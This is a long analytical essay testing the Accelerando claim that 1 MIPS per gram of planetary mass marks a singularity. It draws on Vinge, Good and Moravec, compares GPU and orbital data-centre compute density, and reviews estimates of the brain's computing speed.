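# Forecasting a singularity from computation per gram of matter

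## The claim that one MIPS per gram marks a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress, usually in machine intelligence, becomes so fast or strange that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. One way writers have tried to date it is to add up the computing that every brain and chip does, divide by the mass of the planets, and work out when the result will reach a chosen level.

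The best-known level, 1 MIPS per gram, comes from Charles Stross's science fiction novel *Accelerando* (2005), which interrupts its story with short bulletins on the state of the world. The figure appears in a bulletin in the second chapter, "Troubadour", which is set in the 2010s and was first printed in *Asimov's* magazine in late 2001. Stross gives the planets a combined mass of about 2 × 10^27 kilograms. In his bulletin, forty-five thousand babies are born each day, whose brains add 10^23 MIPS of processing power, and factories make thirty million microprocessors a day, which add another 10^23 MIPS. He has machines accounting for most of the new processing power within ten months. About ten years later, the solar system reaches 1 MIPS per gram, followed by the singularity, "a vanishing point beyond which extrapolating progress becomes meaningless".

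(Some online copies of Stross's text have lost their superscripts and print 10^23 as 1023. Taken literally, that would leave each newborn with about 0.02 MIPS.)

MIPS stands for million instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose estimates of the brain's computing power underlie much of this literature, used this older unit in *The Age of Robots*. People who build AI chips now use FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. The two units measure different things, and no fixed rate converts one into the other. Stross uses both. Elsewhere in the novel, factories in Indonesia and Mexico produce motherboards with processors of more than ten petaflops, or 10^16 FLOP/s.

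A third term, computronium, is easy to confuse with the threshold. The reviewer at Fourmilab defines computronium as matter engineered to do as much computation as its mass and the available energy permit. Later in the book, Stross has shells of it orbiting the sun, built from the wreckage of the inner planets. The figure of 1 MIPS per gram is instead an average over all the planets, nearly all of whose matter is rock, metal and gas that computes nothing. Since the planets weigh 2 × 10^30 grams, the threshold is 2 × 10^30 MIPS in total, wherever the machines are.

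Stross presents all of this as fiction. In a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted in 2023, he describes science fiction authors as "not futurists, we're entertainers". The novel doesn't keep to the claim either. In the fourth chapter, which also appeared in *Asimov's* and is set in the fourth decade of the century, the solar system is already past 1 MIPS per gram and "still pretty dumb". One chapter later the figure is about 1,000 MIPS per gram, and it can hardly rise further until someone dismantles the larger planets. Stross places his "moment of maximum change" there, well beyond the threshold, and the part of the book titled "Singularity" begins only with chapter seven. The story continues for decades after the supposed singularity, and crossing the threshold changes little by itself.

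People still read *Accelerando* almost as a forecast. A LessWrong post, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, collects the book's bulletins into a scenario for a gradual transition to superhuman AI, because its broad strokes still look fairly reasonable under optimistic assumptions. It also warns that Stross was trying to tell a good human story, which introduces its own bias.

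### The argument behind the passage

The bulletin's single paragraph condenses an argument that others had made seriously for more than twenty years. Moravec wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that programmers had failed to reproduce seeing, hearing and common sense largely because their machines were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match a human nervous system. If so, faster machines would remove the main obstacle. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later based a forecast on the same idea. According to the summary in Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012), continuing progress in microelectronics and software produces computers that first equal and then far exceed human reasoning, and Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, drives the process.

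Spelled out, the argument in Stross's paragraph needs six premises:

1. Some single quantity tracks the progress that matters. Stross picks operations per second divided by the mass of the planets.
2. A human brain does a knowable number of operations per second, so that a day's births and a day's chips can go on the same scale.
3. Manufactured computing power keeps growing exponentially for as long as the forecast needs, which here is about eleven years.
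4. One particular level of the quantity marks a change, and that level is 1 MIPS per gram.
5. Beyond that level, extrapolating from earlier trends stops working.
6. Computing power on that scale brings machine intelligence that overtakes the human kind.

A quantity, a brain estimate and a growth trend are enough to compute a date for any level, whether a thousandth of a MIPS per gram or a thousand, but they give no reason to care about one level more than another. The choice of threshold is a separate premise, and it has the least support. Moravec and Kurzweil compared machines with brains, which at least gives their level a meaning, since at parity a machine has the hardware to do what a person does. One MIPS per gram of planet is a round number in convenient units and doesn't correspond to anything comparable. On Stross's later figure of 10^28 MIPS for the whole of humanity, it is about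 two hundred times all human thought, and nobody has explained why two hundred should matter more than two or two thousand.

Critics have sometimes oversimplified the argument. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) reduced it to taking exponential growth to its logical conclusion. That version keeps only one of the six premises, the growth trend. Challenging exponential growth does weaken the forecast, because the predicted date depends on it, but slower growth would only delay that date. Doubts about the threshold, or about the step from hardware to intelligence, are more serious because no amount of growth would resolve them.

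### Three meanings of "singularity"

What is supposed to happen at 1 MIPS per gram depends on what "singularity" means. Anders Sandberg's review *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings and notes that many writers mix several of them. The meanings range from accelerating change to the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth begins to slow. Three of them bear on this claim: a prediction horizon, an intelligence explosion and a mathematical infinity.

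The horizon comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium, he defined the singularity as the point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". For example, he wrote, novelists who tried to extrapolate carefully had come to feel an opaque wall across the future. They had once set their unknowable futures millions of years away, but now found that their extrapolations led to the unknowable quite soon.

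Vinge thought the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would cause the wall. He saw four routes to it: self-aware computers, self-aware large networks, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Three of the four depend on hardware, and because hardware had improved so steadily, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. But he did not treat hardware as enough. He thought the software would probably be tricky, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware was well beyond the brain's power.

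At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge conceded that if the minority was right, there might never be a singularity. Engineers would fail to automate the design work needed for further improvement, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. His argument therefore depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power, and it contains no figure for computation per gram.

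A horizon in this sense depends on the forecaster as well as the world. It is like the point where parallel rails seem to meet, which stays just as far from a viewer who walks along the track. The claim that prediction fails past a certain date is a claim about current methods and knowledge. A measurement of computing power can't establish it without an explanation of why those methods break at that level, which Stross's bulletin doesn't give.

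I. J. Good, a British statistician, set out the reasoning for an intelligence explosion in 1965, in a passage that both Vinge and Sandberg quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century. That did not happen, but his reasoning does not depend on the date.

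This meaning rests on a feedback loop, and the amount of hardware in the world enters only as one ingredient. A civilisation could pass 1 MIPS per gram with machines that have no talent for designing machines, and then nothing would explode. Equally, the loop could start in a single building while the average over the planets was still indistinguishable from zero. A commenter on LessWrong drew the same contrast between two novels. In *Accelerando* sheer abundance of computing carries society beyond human comprehension, while in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* a particular algorithm does it, once somebody runs it. (Another commenter objected that Vinge's algorithm, too, can run only in a region of space whose physics permits a great deal of computation, which is fair. Hardware may be necessary without being what sets things off.)

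A mathematical singularity is a date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. Ordinary exponential growth never produces one. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty, but it is always finite. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Sandberg calls this meaning "infinite progress" and remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible, with the possible exception of the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory has an infinite store of information at the end of a collapsing universe. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* gave the usual physical reason for disbelief, which is that a "simple resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular. Any term in the equation that represents friction, shortage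 or breakdown bends the curve before it reaches infinity.

Sandberg, by contrast, worried that the word "singularity" had led people to assume that every technological singularity involves a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the idea as unphysical. That objection doesn't apply to Vinge's or Good's ideas, since neither requires anything to become infinite. Something could also be a singularity in one of the three senses but not another. Change could become too rapid to forecast without any machine improving itself, and an intelligence explosion could run for a while and then stop at a physical limit.

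Stross's paragraph draws on two of them. The "vanishing point" is a horizon of prediction, and the approaching "intelligence spike" in the next sentence sounds like Good's intelligence explosion. Nothing in the paragraph is infinite, and growth with a constant doubling time cannot reach infinity in a finite time. The slides for Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) list the novel, along with Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Moravec's *Robot*, as an example of a soft takeoff, a transition that takes years and whose exact beginning and end may be debatable. A threshold of exactly one MIPS per gram seems too precise for such a transition.

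### Stross's own later view

Stross knew the people who seriously held these views. In February 2001, about eight months before "Troubadour" appeared, he replied to Max More in a discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death (Stross, 2001, *Re: The non-existence of posthumans*). Opinion on the list varied more than outsiders tend to suppose. More described himself as something of a singularity sceptic and expected a swell of change rather than the spike others predicted.

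Ten years on, readers of the novel were writing to Stross assuming he believed in the singularity, and in June 2011 he answered them with an essay, *Three arguments against the singularity*. In the opening, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*, he complains that they take him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". A blogger's post, *What’s the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (2011), lists the essay's three targets as human-level artificial intelligence, uploading a mind into a computer, and living in a simulation. Stross did not claim to have disproved a future singularity, but he forecast no hard take-off, no slow one, and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst" of any kind, in a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011). He expected increasingly solicitous machines that sense and respond to people's needs.

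Stross argued that such machines would have no sense of self to compete with their owners' requirements, and would treat those requirements as their own. He therefore thought a machine like that was no more likely to bootstrap itself to a higher level of intelligence than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride off without you. He was less dismissive of uploading, which he thought was not obviously impossible unless one believes that mind and body are separate substances. He expected long theological arguments if it ever became practical.

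Stross disputes the step from computing power to runaway intelligence, not the bulletin's arithmetic. A solar system could fill up with obliging machines and pass 1 MIPS per gram without the machines becoming any less obliging. That step is reasonable to question, but it is less clear whether his objection succeeds. Good's loop requires a machine that is very good at designing machines and an owner who asks it to design a better one. The machine doesn't need ambitions, because a perfectly solicitous assistant would do as it was asked.

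## Choosing which operations and which matter to count

The argument's first premise is that a single quantity tracks the progress that matters. That quantity, compute density, is operations per second divided by grams, so a forecaster has to decide what counts as an operation and which matter to weigh. The choice of operation can change the density by a factor of a thousand or more, and the choice of matter can change it by a factor of about 10^22.

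### What counts as an operation

Nvidia rates its current AI chip, the Rubin graphics processing unit (GPU), at 50 petaflops, or 5 × 10^16 operations per second. That figure is for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values. It is also a "sparse" figure, meaning that it counts multiplications the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. The "dense" figure, which leaves those out, is 35 petaflops. The dense speed falls to 4 petaflops on 16-bit numbers and to 0.033 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for simulations. The chip's highest rating is about 1,500 times its lowest.

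Low-precision operations are reasonable to count, since trained AI models often run well on 4-bit numbers. But a forecaster has to use the same precision along the whole curve, because the choice affects the growth rate as well as the level. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell*, a chip from the generation before Rubin does 2.5 petaflops in dense 16-bit arithmetic and 10 in dense 4-bit. Rubin improves on that chip 1.6-fold at 16 bits and 3.5-fold at 4 bits. A curve that starts at 16 bits and ends at 4 shows a 14-fold improvement, most of which comes from the change in precision.

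All of these are also peak speeds, which real work rarely approaches. Rubin can read 19.2 terabytes a second from its memory, or about 38 trillion 4-bit numbers. When a language model writes a reply for a single user, each stored number it uses takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per word fragment. Memory speed therefore limits the chip to at most 77 trillion operations per second, or 0.2% of its dense 4-bit peak. Operators raise this by serving many users at once, so that the chip does more operations with each number it reads. Large training runs commonly sustain a third to a half of the peak. Sustained speed is a more realistic measure for a forecast, but it varies so much from job to job that manufacturers and forecasters mostly quote the peak.

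Instructions, Stross's unit, are even harder to compare. A single GPU instruction can trigger thousands of multiplications and additions, while an early processor without floating-point circuits might need dozens of instructions for one multiplication. The simplest convention counts one dense 16-bit operation as one instruction. This overstates the number of instructions GPUs execute, but correcting for it would not make the threshold valid as a claim about devices.

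### From the chip to the planets

The GB200 NVL72 is a wardrobe-sized computer with 72 of Nvidia's previous-generation GPUs in one rack. Nvidia lists it at 360 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, again a sparse figure. Multiplying SemiAnalysis' dense speed per chip by 72 gives half that, or 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's Exaflop supercomputer-in-a-rack looks like* (2024) puts the rack's weight at 1.36 tonnes and its power draw at 120 kilowatts. Supermicro's datasheet for its own version, *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72*, gives 125 to 135 kilowatts. The device density is therefore about 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per gram, roughly 130,000 times the threshold of 1 MIPS per gram.

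The rack also holds 36 ordinary processors with 72 cores each, which can be counted alone if GPU arithmetic doesn't qualify as instructions. If every core executes ten billion instructions a second, a generous assumption, these processors provide about 19 MIPS per gram of rack. Machines have therefore already passed 1 MIPS per gram by either count, and forecasting is still possible. The threshold is meaningful only as an average over all the planets, which is how Stross's bulletin uses it.

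Between the rack and the solar system there are several other places to stop weighing. The next one up, the rack with its power supply and cooling, is surprisingly hard to pin down on the ground. The rack already contains power shelves, a bus bar and cooling manifolds, as Nvidia's *Hardware* documents. Outside it stand pumps, chillers and transformers, then a power station, and there is no obvious reason to stop at the station's fence. A satellite removes the ambiguity because somebody has to launch every part of it. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, estimates 34 to 59 kilograms of spacecraft per kilowatt of computing. At those weights, a GB200 rack with everything it needs to run in orbit would come to between 4 and 8 tonnes. (The upper figure adds the rack separately, in case Turyshev's budget leaves it out.)

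| Matter in the denominator | Mass in grams | Speed in FLOP/s | FLOP/s per gram | Relative to 1 MIPS per gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon of one GPU | 3 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^14 | 800 million times above |
| GB200 rack | 1.4 × 10^6 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 1.3 × 10^11 | 130,000 times above |
| Rack with orbital power and cooling | 4–8 × 10^6 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 2–4 × 10^10 | 20,000–40,000 times above |
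| All machines on Earth | 3 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^9 | 5,000 times above |
| The Earth | 6 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 40 billion times below |
| The planets | 2 × 10^30 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 7.5 × 10^-8 | 13 trillion times below |

Two of these masses are rough guesses. The GPU consists of two pieces of silicon, each about 8 square centimetres in area and three-quarters of a millimetre thick, so it weighs roughly 3 grams without memory or packaging. For all machines on Earth, the table assumes ten billion phones, computers and servers averaging three kilograms each, with the combined speed of 100 gigawatts of GB200 racks. That speed is deliberately generous, because Turyshev cites a projection for all US data centres in 2028 whose upper end is an average load of 66 gigawatts. The shortfall is a factor of 13 trillion, so it would still exceed a trillion after an error of a factor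 of ten in either direction.

The largest drop in density, a factor of 200 trillion, comes from dividing the same computers' operations per second by the mass of the Earth instead of the mass of the machines. Since the mass of the planets doesn't change, system-wide density is just installed compute in unusual units. Dividing the world's total by 2 × 10^30 grams relabels the vertical axis of the growth curve without changing its shape, so a forecaster could use total operations per second and get the same date.

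At the computation per kilogram of a GB200 rack, reaching the full threshold of 2 × 10^30 MIPS would take 1.5 × 10^22 kilograms of racks, or about a fifth of the mass of the Moon. Including orbital power and cooling raises the total to roughly the mass of the Moon. Better hardware would reduce the amount, but with machines like today's, reaching the threshold would depend as much on mining and construction as on computing.

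### Orbital data centres

A computer's weight per operation rarely matters on Earth, but in orbit it determines whether a project makes sense. This recently became a practical question. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's plan to launch a million solar-powered satellites as data centres, under the name Starmind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Amazon's satellite subsidiary, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the commission to refuse. Concerns filed with the commission included collisions and satellites that fail to dispose of themselves properly. SpaceX will lose the licence unless it has a first satellite working by November 2033, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

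Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates the weight of a one-megawatt orbital data centre by adding up its parts. Pumps, power conversion and steering add a quarter to the computers' power demand, so the solar panels must supply 1.25 megawatts. He assumes that a finished array yields 100 watts per kilogram. After allowing for losses and ageing, he arrives at 5,640 square metres of panels weighing 16.9 tonnes.

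All of that power ends up as heat, which a satellite can only radiate away as infrared light because there is no air or water to carry it off. At 350 kelvin (77 °C), a square metre of Turyshev's radiator emits 651 watts. It also absorbs about 150 watts from its surroundings, so it sheds a net 501 watts. Dividing 1.25 million watts by 501 gives 2,500 square metres of radiator, which weighs 12.5 tonnes at 5 kilograms per square metre. Structure, propulsion, communications, shielding and the packaging of the computers add another 5 to 30 tonnes and bring the total to 34 to 59 tonnes.

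The budget includes no batteries, because Turyshev puts the satellite in an orbit along the line between day and night, where it stays in sunlight. For orbits that pass through the Earth's shadow, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds roughly 5 to 10 tonnes of batteries per megawatt, before any spares. New Atlas describes a mix of near-polar orbits and orbits inclined at 30 degrees for Starmind's satellites. Those at 30 degrees will need batteries, because a low satellite at that inclination passes through shadow each time it circles the Earth.

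In June 2026 SpaceX put its first design, AI1, at roughly 70 kilowatts per ton, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). That is about 14 tonnes per megawatt, which is less than half of Turyshev's minimum and also less than the 22.8 tonnes he calculates for panels and radiators alone under idealised conditions.

The radiators explain some of the gap. SpaceX's design has 110 square metres of them for 120 kilowatts of sustained computing, while Turyshev's method gives 300. But New Atlas describes the radiators as double-sided, which brings the total to 220. Running them about twenty degrees hotter than Turyshev assumes would make up the rest, so the area is credible. The dispute is mainly about how little the panels, radiators and structure can weigh. Turyshev's array is in the middle of the range he cites for spacecraft, 30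 to 165 watts per kilogram, so a company with much lighter arrays could beat his total. But SpaceX published its figure days before selling shares to the public, and no AI1 satellite has flown. Turyshev's range is safer to calculate with than SpaceX's figure, which is a target.

The computers themselves are getting lighter too. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Rubin rack designed with SpaceX for orbit. It weighs about half a tonne and is due to launch in 2027, according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026). It has the same 72 GPUs as the ground version, which does 288 petaflops in dense 16-bit arithmetic. If the orbital version is as fast, its device density is 5.8 × 10^11 FLOP/s per gram.

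Counting the rest of the satellite, including its power and cooling equipment, reduces that density by a factor of between 5 and 20. Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (2026) gives AI1 an average of 175 kilowatts for computing, up from the June figure. At 70 kilowatts per ton, the satellite weighs 2.5 tonnes and has a density of 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s per gram, about the same as a GB200 rack in a building. On Turyshev's figures, it weighs 6 to 10 tonnes and has a density of between 3 × 10^10 and 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per gram.

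So improving the rack's device density would achieve very little. If Kyber Galaxy weighed nothing, the 2.5-tonne satellite would be only a fifth lighter. An even more optimistic proposal, *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026), reaches 112.5 kilowatts per ton by spreading the chips across the backs of the solar panels. The computing hardware accounts for about 7% of each panel's weight, and the radiators for about three-quarters. More computation per kilogram requires chips that use less power, because the mass of the panels and radiators grows in proportion to the power.

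Turyshev also calculates how much a satellite can cost per kilogram and still match a data centre on the ground, where buildings, power and cooling cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. A satellite at 40 kilograms per kilowatt matches that only if building and launching it together cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. At SpaceX's 14 kilograms per kilowatt, the limit rises to between $700 and $2,800. Both ranges are below the published price of a Falcon 9, SpaceX's current rocket, which works out at $3,360 per kilogram for the launch alone. The plan therefore depends on Starship, the larger reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing, being much cheaper than Falcon 9.

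The full constellation of a million satellites, each with a Kyber Galaxy, would do about 3 × 10^23 FLOP/s. Averaged over the mass of the planets, that is about one seven-trillionth of 1 MIPS per gram on Stross's scale.

### Mass against cost, energy and volume

Mass has some advantages as a denominator. Unlike a dollar, a gram is the same in every country and decade. Mass also applies equally to a chip, a satellite and a brain, and it relates computing to the supply of matter, which is large but finite. These are good reasons to use mass for questions about the far future, such as how much computation a solar system could hold.

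Device density is a poor measure of progress, though. Kyber Galaxy has a third of the mass and volume of the rack it derives from, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia and SpaceX Unveil Kyber Galaxy, a Half-Ton AI Supercomputer* (2026). Nvidia therefore roughly tripled the device density by redesigning the box around the same number of chips. (Musk says the orbital version will also be faster, but nobody has verified that.) A forecaster plotting operations per gram would record a threefold increase and might well mistake it for an advance in computing.

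Buyers of ground-based hardware want other numbers. Nvidia advertises the ground version by its cost per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and by tokens per megawatt. It also gives the total speed of a 100-megawatt site, but its specification doesn't list a weight. Cost is arguably the best measure for forecasts of the next few years, since it largely determines how much hardware anyone buys. But prices also change with shortages and profit margins, so a supply problem can look like a setback in technology. There is no sensible price to use for forecasts over a century or on the scale of a solar system.

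Energy is the best of the four for most purposes. Like mass, it is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on markets, and it is also what operators are short of. According to Turyshev, data centres on the ground often have to wait for grid connections, firm supply and equipment. Even in orbit, most of the mass supplies power or removes heat, so a forecast of operations per watt would largely predict operations per kilogram. Operations per watt can also be compared directly with the physical limits on computing, while a figure per gram first needs further assumptions about power.

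Volume matters when chips have to work as one machine. Light travels only about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and signals in a wire are slower, so the chips need to sit close together. For this reason, Nvidia packs 72 GPUs into a single rack and joins them with short copper cables. But volume is a poor guide to the combined capacity of machines that work separately, which make up most of a worldwide total. A rocket can also reach its mass limit before its volume limit. In the integrated-panel proposal, folded arrays weighing up to 197 tons would fit, but the designers stop at 150 to leave a margin on mass.

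## Estimating how much computation a gram of brain does

Comparing a brain with a rack of GPUs requires the brain's weight and its operations per second. An adult human brain weighs roughly 1,500 grams. Its speed is harder to determine, because neurons don't execute instructions or multiply floating-point numbers. Published figures therefore give the speed a computer would need to do the brain's job, which is not quite the same as the brain's own speed.

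Researchers have estimated the brain's computing speed in two main ways. One is to find a part of the nervous system whose job a program already does, count the program's operations, and scale up to the whole brain. The other is to count the brain's parts and add up the operations needed to simulate each one. The estimates below range from 10^12 to 10^25 operations per second.

### Moravec's retina calculation

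Moravec scaled up from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand its function fairly well, and he had spent his career programming robots to see. Besides detecting light, the retina compares neighbouring points and successive moments. The results travel to the brain along the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres, each carrying signals about edges and movement in one patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, went from there to the whole brain in five steps:

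1. The retina makes about a million edge or motion detections per image.
2. It processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one comparable detection.
4. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
5. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

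The Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* quotes a later version in which Moravec compares weights instead of volumes. He puts the retina's processing circuitry at 0.02 grams, so the retina's 1,000 MIPS comes to 50,000 MIPS per gram. At that density a 1,500-gram brain would need 75 million MIPS, which he rounds up to 100 million. Dividing the rounded total by 1,500 grams gives 67,000 MIPS per gram, which differs from 50,000 only because of the rounding. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) applied the 50,000 figure to a gram of rat brain and called it "a risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along.

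The weight of 0.02 grams looks too low. Moravec describes the circuitry as a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which would weigh about 0.03 grams. A human retina covers about 11 square centimetres, more than three times the area of his patch, so a layer of that thickness weighs about 0.11 grams. If his other steps are correct, the density falls to 9,000 MIPS per gram and the estimate for the whole brain falls to 14 million MIPS, about a seventh of his figure.

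His own estimates changed by more than that. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got 10^12 operations a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. For his 1998 book he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. This last tenfold rise came entirely from the switch to volume, since his estimate for the retina had not changed. His 1998 figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain give a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by them would put the brain at 10^12, a hundredth of his volume-based estimate.

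Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used chess as an independent check on his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Moravec estimated that chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess play was the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would explain why the two were roughly equal.

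This is a weak check, because nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec needed it to be one-thirtieth, which he judged plausible, but one-third or one-thousandth would have been just as hard to rule out. The number of instructions a task needs also depends heavily on how good the program is. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a performance rating above Kasparov's best, though against weaker opponents. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second. At 16,000 instructions per position, that is about 320 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of what Deep Blue used.

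Moravec also checked his estimate using memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, and at that ratio the brain would again come to 100 million MIPS. But he attributed the ratio to what customers wanted to buy and to the convenience of a machine that can run through its memory in about a second, so it may not apply to brains.

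### Other estimates, by function and by parts

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used the same approach as Moravec on different tissue. A simulation of the brain regions that locate sounds needed about 10^11 calculations a second. Those regions contain about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10^14, which matches Moravec's estimate. Scaling up a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps control movement, gave 10^15 for the whole brain. Kurzweil adopted 10^16 to be conservative. He had reached nearly the same number in 1999 by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection.

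*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is a much more careful attempt, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He put the most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation a model of the brain's mechanisms would need to perform the brain's tasks.

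Carlsmith's calculation starts with signals crossing synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a pulse, or spike, 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. The simplest model uses one floating-point operation (FLOP) for each spike, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 for more complicated effects. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

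Modeling when neurons fire also takes computation. A very simple model takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron and a detailed electrical model takes a million, so 10^11 neurons again need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Learning falls in a similar range, because most of the learning rules he considered need only a few operations per spike. He doubts that chemical signals, the brain's non-neuronal cells or changes in blood flow add much, partly because many of their effects are slow or spread over whole groups of cells.

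Carlsmith also considered estimates based on scaling up from known functions, as Moravec did, and on the brain's energy budget and internal communication. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Both judgements assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in 2008 what it would take to emulate a brain. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence for AI forecasts, reports their figures for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible: 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The lowest figure is for a network of spiking neurons. The 10^22 emulation divides neurons into about 10^15 small compartments and performs 1,000 operations on each 10,000 times a second. The 10^25 emulation uses ten times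 as many compartments and also tracks about a hundred chemicals in them.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | Per gram of brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled up by size | 10^14 | 7 × 10^10 |
| Kurzweil | Simulated brain regions, scaled up with a margin | 10^16 | 7 × 10^12 |
| Carlsmith, low end | Synapses and neurons, simple models | 10^13 | 7 × 10^9 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | Overall judgement | 10^15 | 7 × 10^11 |
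| Carlsmith, high end | Synapses and neurons, detailed models | 10^17 | 7 × 10^13 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation of spiking neurons | 10^18 | 7 × 10^14 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation of electrical compartments | 10^22 | 7 × 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation including chemistry | 10^25 | 7 × 10^21 |

Much of the spread comes from modelling choices. Carlsmith's simplest model computes at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A model that updates 10^15 synapses every millisecond, whether or not anything has happened there, needs 10^18 operations a second even at one operation per update. So the lowest emulation figure could describe the same brain as Carlsmith's central one.

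The figures in Stross's bulletin imply about 2 × 10^24 operations per second for each newborn. That is 20 billion times Moravec's estimate and close to the rate needed to emulate the brain's chemistry.

### Whether the retina is typical

Scaling up from the retina assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per gram. The Foresight Institute article gives three reasons to doubt this: evolution has probably optimised the retina for its own job, the retina doesn't learn, and it doesn't consist mainly of bundles of wiring. For these reasons, the article lowers the estimate to between 10^13 and 10^14 operations a second.

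White matter is a good reason to lower the estimate. These insulated fibres, which connect distant parts of the brain, make up roughly half the volume of the human cerebral hemispheres and mostly carry signals without transforming them. The retina may well also do more computation per gram than ordinary brain tissue. As the Foresight Institute points out, its processing circuitry lies in front of the light sensors, so light has to pass through it. This favours thin, transparent tissue with small neurons.

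Learning, by contrast, raises the estimate because it requires extra computation. On Carlsmith's figures, it probably adds less than a factor of ten to a simple model. Larger neurons could also each compute more, because they have room for more synapses. That was roughly Moravec's reason for scaling by volume, which is fair if the extra volume goes into synapses rather than long fibers.

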